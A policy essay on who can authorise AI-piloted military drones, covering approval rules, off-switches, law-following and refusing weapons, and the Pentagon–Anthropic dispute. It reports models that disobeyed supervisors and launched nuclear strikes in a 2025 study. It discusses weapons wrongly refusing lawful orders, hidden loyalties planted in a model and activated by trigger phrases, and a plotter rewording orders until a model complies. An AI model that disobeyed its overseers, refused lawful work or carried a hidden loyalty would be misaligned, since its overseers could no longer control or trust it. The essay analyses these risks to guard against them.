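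This arrangement doesn't help against a supplier who has hidden a flaw in the weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers, so that no single one could enable a coup by subverting its own products. If 2,000 drones are a decisive share, any one of four suppliers of 2,500 each could deliver a decisive force. With eight suppliers of 1,250 each, a thief would need drones from at least two. But the suppliers may all use AI from the same company to design or pilot their drones, which would make that company a single point of failure. Kane and Chaudhry's account of US Central Command, which used one company's model through another company's platform, shows that a military can come to depend on a single combination of products during a war.

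Davidson and colleagues want people to be able to stop stolen drones as a last resort, using a remote off-switch hard-coded into each weapon so that it works even if the weapon's AI would misinterpret or ignore the command. A drone that received the signal would land or return to base.

The thief can try to block the signal, though. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that calls on Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, notes that autonomy is especially useful where an enemy has cut communications, which is also where no human can step in. Drones could instead stop when they lose contact, so that blocking the signal has the same effect as using the switch. But an invader with a strong enough jammer could then ground the country's defences. A reasonable compromise is to make the rule depend on location. In the border strip, a drone that loses contact would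 continue until its order expires, and over a city it would break off at once.

Whoever can recall the fleet can also disarm the country, so recall needs its own approval rule. If any one of the five keyholders can order it, an enemy has to threaten only one person. Requiring two to agree means the enemy must threaten two, but it still lets any two cancel a mission that the other three have approved. A mission would therefore continue only if at least four keyholders supported or tolerated it. That may be too strict for fighting an invasion but about right for an operation at home.

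### An order to surround parliament

Parliament is due to dismiss the prime minister on Friday. On Thursday night she orders 500 drones to surround the building.

With separate officers, she needs ten who will obey. If the officers stationed around the capital refuse, she can try to replace them, as Deng's government replaced General Xu. A careful plotter would have moved ten loyal officers to the capital months earlier, in an ordinary round of postings. So the country has to guard appointments as carefully as orders. For example, it could require all five keyholders to approve a new officer's certificate for drones near the capital, and have the certificate take effect only after two weeks.

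Other officers might send their own drones to protect parliament. Rival forces can stop a coup, but De Bruin's research suggests they also make a coup more likely to grow into a civil war. The drones' designers have to decide whether one group may attack another. If the software forbids it, two feuding colonels can't use their drones to fight over the capital, but loyal officers can't use theirs to stop the ten disloyal officers either. The software could instead allow an attack on a group once the keyholders have declared it to be in rebellion. The prime minister would then try to have the loyal groups declared rebels, so the declaration would need the signature of at least one keyholder she can't dismiss.

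Joint approval by three of five wouldn't stop her if the defence minister and the chief of staff, both of whom she appointed, gave her their signatures. This is a good reason to require more approvers for some missions than for others. The combined design might use these rules:

| Mission | Approval that each drone requires |
|---|---|
| Defence of the border strip under the standing order | Its own officer |
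| A larger or more distant attack | Its own officer and 3 of the 5 keyholders |
| Any armed flight over the country's own towns | Its own officer and all 5 keyholders, after an hour in which a court can veto |

Under a unanimity rule, the leader of the opposition can block the prime minister, but so can anyone who kidnaps the leader of the opposition. That would make unanimity a terrible rule at the border. The country can accept the risk in the capital, because it still has police and soldiers there, who can refuse an unlawful order. Failing to act in the capital also does much less harm than failing to act during an invasion.

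The rule for towns has to apply even to a single drone. Otherwise the prime minister could split her order into ten small ones, each below the limit. The rule should also depend on where the drone is, not on how she describes the mission, since she might call the members of parliament terrorists or foreign agents. An attacker could still fake the satellite navigation signals and make a drone over parliament calculate that it was at the border, unless it also checked its position with its cameras. Someone could also alter the map of towns, so a change to the map should need as many approvals as a flight over a town.

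A court's veto can be useful even when the leader of the opposition also has one, because all five keyholders could agree on something illegal, such as an attack on a region whose people both main parties dislike. Judges could stop that if they saw the order itself and not a minister's summary.

The veto also depends on what happens if the court doesn't reply. If silence counts as consent, the prime minister can get around the veto by cutting the judges' telephone lines for an hour. If it counts as refusal, anyone who cuts the lines can keep the drones on the ground, which is again acceptable over towns, so silence should count as refusal. The court will still be little help if the prime minister has appointed most of its judges, or if armed men are standing in their offices.

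### Hundreds of orders a day

The war on the northern border goes on for months. Suppose each of the 200 groups needs four new orders a day. If the keyholders had to approve all 800 orders, they could spend 54 seconds on each in a twelve-hour day.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that a person who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping them. It contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Petrov had only one alarm to think about, and some time to doubt it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people imagine someone like Petrov when they ask for a "human in the loop", and argues that having a human there doesn't remove the dangers.

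Software can also pressure people to agree. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, an AI system warns an officer that delay is increasing the risk to NATO forces "by 42% per minute", and a colleague reminds her that the system was almost always right in training. She can't check the figure in time, and its precision makes it harder to ignore.

The keyholders can avoid approving orders without thought by making fewer decisions. If they approve two or three missions a day, each with a fixed area and duration, they have hours to consider each one, and the officers can give the other orders within those limits. The keyholders should also get their information from different sources, because five people with the same AI adviser may all repeat its mistakes, a danger that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call "algorithmic monoculture". The army could also occasionally send them a false order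 that they ought to refuse. Airport security services run a similar test when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice.

Broad missions can endanger civilians. A keyholder who approves attacks on armoured vehicles in a valley for six hours hasn't checked whether a particular vehicle is a tank or a tractor. Joint approval at the top can restrain a prime minister, but it does little to prevent such mistakes, so the officer and the drone's designers still have to guard against them.

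Suppose the drones do destroy a bus in that valley. Three keyholders approved the mission, a staff officer drew the area, and another officer launched the drones. Each may have assumed that someone else had checked for buses. The investigation that Deveraux wants after every mishap would have to settle who was to blame. The law could make each approver as responsible as if she had signed alone. It could also require each to certify something specific. The defence minister might certify that the information about the target is recent, and the speaker that the order is lawful, much as Betts and Waxman proposed for nuclear weapons.

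Approvers who can be punished only for approving will learn to refuse. The investigators therefore need to review refusals too, including any that let an enemy through. But a prime minister could use a record of refusals to decide whom to dismiss, so a court could keep it sealed until there was something to investigate.

### Where the nuclear precedent runs out

Nuclear states have had decades to work out how to stop a few people, or a thief, from misusing nuclear weapons. They designed their solutions for weapons that are few, expensive and closely guarded. The United States stockpiles about 3,700 nuclear warheads, while Ukraine built well over a million drones in 2024. Engineers can build an elaborate lock deep inside a warhead, but a lock of that quality could cost more than a small attack drone, which may cost only a few hundred dollars.

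Signatures suit drones better than unlocking codes do, because an army at war loses drones every day, whereas a missing nuclear bomb is a national emergency. If every drone contained the same secret code, as the Minuteman missiles supposedly did with their eight zeros, the enemy could get it from a captured drone within a week.

Nuclear command is also built around a decision that a president may never have to make. American doctrine, as quoted by Shanahan, defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations and requires it to be "assured, timely, secure, survivable, and enduring". A leader might have minutes or weeks to decide, but once the missiles are launched there is nothing more to command. Drones need new orders for as long as the war lasts, so the keyholders can't approve every order. But drones, unlike missiles, can often be called back,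 so a keyholder who learns ten minutes after the launch that someone deceived her may still be able to stop the attack.

The biggest difference from nuclear weapons may be that a plotter can get drones elsewhere. Hardly anyone can make a nuclear weapon without a state's help, because the material is so scarce. Someone who can't get five signatures for the official fleet might instead buy drones and arm them, or have a friendly factory build some that don't check signatures. Davidson and colleagues warn that a head of state could misuse the procurement system to build such a force as a personal guard. They want governments to oversee factories and robots based on what they could quickly be turned into, whatever their official purpose. So a parliament that has shared out the keys to 10,000 drones also needs to know how many other drones are in the country and who could arm them.

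## Weapons that refuse unlawful orders, and the companies that build them

If enough keyholders agree to issue an unlawful order, it will have all the signatures the drones require. Soldiers have sometimes refused unlawful orders, and several writers now propose training the machines that replace soldiers to refuse them too.

### Loyalty within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of loyal AI agent. An "AI henchman" serves its user and will break the law for her if she is likely to get away with it. A law-following AI is also loyal, "but only within the bounds of the law". A henchman might refuse to help a minister falsify her expenses if an auditor was likely to notice. But it would help her surround parliament if it expected the coup to succeed, because nobody would be left to punish her.

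O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the threat of prosecution deters officials from following illegal orders but does not deter software. A government that replaced its officials with obedient software would lose that restraint.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in government should first have to demonstrate that it follows the law and would continue to do so "even when instructed not to". They care most about the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and don't expect an agent to obey every regulation. They don't want programmers to translate statutes into code, because current AI models can already read laws and reason about them. The proposal mainly concerns work done at a computer, though they mention operating military drones as one power that such agents might hold.

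Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their Forethought report that developers should train autonomous weapons to comply with the law and "robustly refuse orders to break" it. More tentatively, they suggest "a hard line against AI weapons firing on domestic citizens". Inside the country, the weapons could attack only foreign invaders or other AI systems, and human soldiers would deal with any rebellion.

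The ban on firing at citizens is cruder than a duty to obey the law, but it requires less legal judgement. It also means that a ruler who wants to shoot protesters still needs soldiers, who may refuse. But the rule allows attacks on AI systems, so a plotter could use his drones to destroy those loyal to parliament, then send a few hundred armed supporters to arrest its members. Drones could also surround parliament without firing. That would frighten the people inside only if they didn't know about the ban or suspected that someone had removed it, so the government should publish the rule and let outsiders check that it is still in place.

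### One of the "many hands"

Anthropic included a similar idea in *Claude's Constitution*, the document it uses to train its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also worry that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and citizens whose cooperation a power grab needs. They want Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps several, of those "many hands". "Just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

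Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the methods are fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold the powerful to account, and whether the powerful are acting openly. The most flagrant power grabs are on a short list of things Claude must never assist, however good the argument seems.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, compares this passage to conscientious objection, a term people normally use only for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. For a weapon, reliable refusal matters more than whether Claude has a conscience. It's unclear how far the passage applies to military models. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's general-access models and say that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The Pentagon has used a separate version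 called Claude Gov.

The two approaches differ most when the law is bad. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to align AI with laws because, in a democracy, elected legislatures make them. But a law-following weapon would probably have entered Beijing in 1989, since the Chinese state treated martial law as lawful and put General Xu on trial for refusing. Askell and colleagues want Claude to support checks on power even where the law doesn't require them. This could protect citizens from a tyrant's decrees, but it would also let a company decide, through training, which laws a weapon obeys. Giving a company that power seems acceptable only for the most flagrant abuses, because an elected government needs to know that its weapons will carry out lawful orders.

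### Ten thousand copies

Each soldier decides for himself whether to obey an order, though he watches what his comrades do. Copies of one AI model that receive the same order and information will probably respond alike, so either nearly the whole fleet will refuse or hardly any of it will. Askell and colleagues give a related warning that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations".

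The ruler who needed 2,000 of his 10,000 soldiers to clear a square would succeed if each soldier had a 70% chance of refusing, but fail if each had a 95% chance. If he instead had 10,000 drones that ran the same model and always responded identically, there would be a 30% chance that the whole fleet would obey in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. Identical drones are therefore a better safeguard than soldiers against an order that many soldiers would obey, but a worse one against an order that nearly all soldiers would refuse.

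Unlike General Grachev in Moscow, drones also don't wait to see who is winning, and a ruler can't frighten them with prison. But while a colonel asked to join a coup may report the plotter, a plotter with a copy of the drones' model on his office computer can keep rewording the order until the model complies. If each wording independently has a 5% chance of working, he has a 64% chance of finding one that works within twenty attempts, and he can then send it to every drone.

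Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Askell and colleagues are more cautious and generally want Claude to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. An alert would make rehearsals riskier, but a computer with no network connection can't send one, so the country should also keep copies of the model away from the people who command the drones.

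Using different models in different parts of the fleet offers limited protection against a coup and can even make one more likely. Suppose a fifth of the drones is enough for a coup, and ten unrelated models each run a tenth of the fleet. The plotter needs at least two of the models to comply. If each has a 5% chance of complying, his overall chance is 8.6%, compared with 5% if one model ran the whole fleet. It would be better to put two unrelated models in every drone and let either of them refuse. His chance would then be 0.25% (0.05²) if the models' errors are independent, which they may not be.

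### Disputed law and false reports

A weapon can't reliably refuse unlawful orders if its information is false. Suppose the prime minister falsely tells the drones that gunmen have taken parliament hostage, and orders them to surround the building. If her report were true, the order might well be lawful. Soldiers sent there would see members walking in with their briefcases, and could ask them what was going on. Askell and colleagues note that Claude often can't verify what people tell it, take time to reflect, or consult trusted colleagues, and that someone may be deliberately deceiving it.

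An enemy could also trick weapons into refusing lawful orders. On the first night of an invasion, it might broadcast a forged court ruling that the prime minister has lost office and her orders are void. If every drone accepted the ruling, the enemy would ground the fleet without stealing any credentials.

The law can be unclear even when the facts are not. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an AI should determine its obligations in such cases, though they expect future agents to be able to consult lawyers in hard ones. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) isn't meant to present a consensus.

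A country could settle part of this in advance by naming a court whose signed rulings the drones must accept. The judges would then decide who is lawfully in office, and the drones would only have to check the court's signature. The signature would also protect against forged rulings, unless someone stole the court's key.

### Refusing orders in wartime

Any weapon that can refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. In the earlier example, the country's 200 drone groups receive 800 orders a day during the war, or 292,000 a year. Suppose one of these orders is part of a coup and the drones refuse it, but they also wrongly refuse one lawful order in a thousand. They would refuse about 292 lawful orders that year. Officers would soon treat every refusal as a fault and demand an override, which the plotters could use too.

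The enemy would also look for ways to cause refusals. If they captured a drone, they could test its model to learn which situations make it refuse, then create those situations on the battlefield.

It therefore makes sense to have a narrow refusal rule at the border and a strict one over the country's own towns. If the drones receive ten orders a year to fly armed over towns and wrongly refuse one in ten, the country loses about one mission a year, which police or soldiers could probably carry out instead.

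A drone should refuse an unlawful order before take-off if it can, because abandoning an attack halfway may leave friendly troops exposed. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about Claude, comparing it to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation rather than stop partway through.

### Whether models act on their principles

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". They promise that Anthropic will disclose such departures, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models. An army would also need evidence from sources other than the supplier.

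*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses a 2025 study of twelve models in simulated settings, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now out of date, and the study didn't test an actual weapon. Still, an army that wants to know whether a model will refuse to attack parliament should give it that order in thousands of realistic simulations and give little weight to its stated principles.

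### Who sets the rule

Someone has to write the refusal rule and correct it if it is wrong. Anthropic wants to keep that power over Claude for now. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, and currently rank this above its other ethical principles, because training is imperfect and a model may have bad values without anyone realising. This is sensible, but it means that whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, whereas a ruler who replaces a disobedient general can't rewrite the new general's conscience.

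A question raised in a Lawfare commentary is where a company gets the authority to write a constitution at all. For weapons, the answer depends partly on what the supplier can still do after the sale.

| What the supplier keeps | How it can restrain a commander | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the contract | The supplier can object or stop selling | The army may break the term without the supplier knowing |
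| A refusal trained into the model | The model can refuse without the supplier's involvement | The model may refuse lawful orders |
| The supply of new versions | The supplier can strengthen the refusal | A thief or a corrupt executive may tamper with every drone |
| Live access to the weapons | The supplier can stop an attack | The supplier gains command of the weapons without being elected |

A supplier with live access is in effect a keyholder, even if the law doesn't name it as one. It could stop a coup, but it could also support a coup or ground the fleet during an invasion, and so could a thief who broke into the company. A refusal trained into the model before delivery seems safer, because the army can test it and no one at the company can switch it on or off during a war.

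### Hidden loyalties

A model can also refuse people it should obey. An AI system has a *hidden loyalty* if someone has built it to serve one person's aims while it appears to serve its owner. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to do this, though an official or a foreign spy might. If AI systems mostly built their own successors, the company's head could order them to pass the loyalty on to each new generation. The model the army bought could then pass all its tests and still obey him during a coup. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but that deception was basic and easy to detect.

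Testing alone might never reveal a hidden loyalty. Suppose a particular four-word phrase activates it, and each word could be any of 10,000. There are 10 million billion possible phrases, and testing a million every second would take about 300 years.

Davidson and colleagues therefore propose *alignment audits*, in which investigators search the model and its development process for hidden aims. The auditors, preferably independent of the company, would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and the record of every change to it. The company could also have different teams control different stages of development, so that one person couldn't easily plant a loyalty. After training, it could take a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies in several places. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty planted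 before it was taken.

Audits can't yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, because methods for examining the inside of an AI model don't produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring their neutrons. Until audits can provide such evidence, an army has good reason to use a second model from another company as a check.

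### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over how much say a supplier should have over how its products are used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

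On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He made the designation formal in March.

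The government argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote its risk assessment, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its restrictions. If so, the Pentagon would in effect have needed Anthropic's approval for those uses, and an unanswered call could have stopped a lawful mission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position and stresses the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

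Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's right to make military decisions. In its view, Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the people who wrote existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The court record shows that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon was using it. It could supply new models, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each one first. The fear that Anthropic would sabotage a model during an operation is therefore unconvincing. Anthropic could in principle have planted a hidden loyalty before delivery, but so could any other AI company, and the government conceded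 that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.

Two courts reached opposite results. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the government had designated it under two laws, which it had to challenge separately. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused one of the laws. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

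On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

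On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

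Neither court had to decide whether weapons should refuse unlawful orders. Even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its AI supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns. A supplier's conditions can therefore restrain a commander only until he finds another supplier. If a country wants its weapons to refuse certain orders, its legislature must require this of every supplier and let someone other than the commander test whether the weapons comply.
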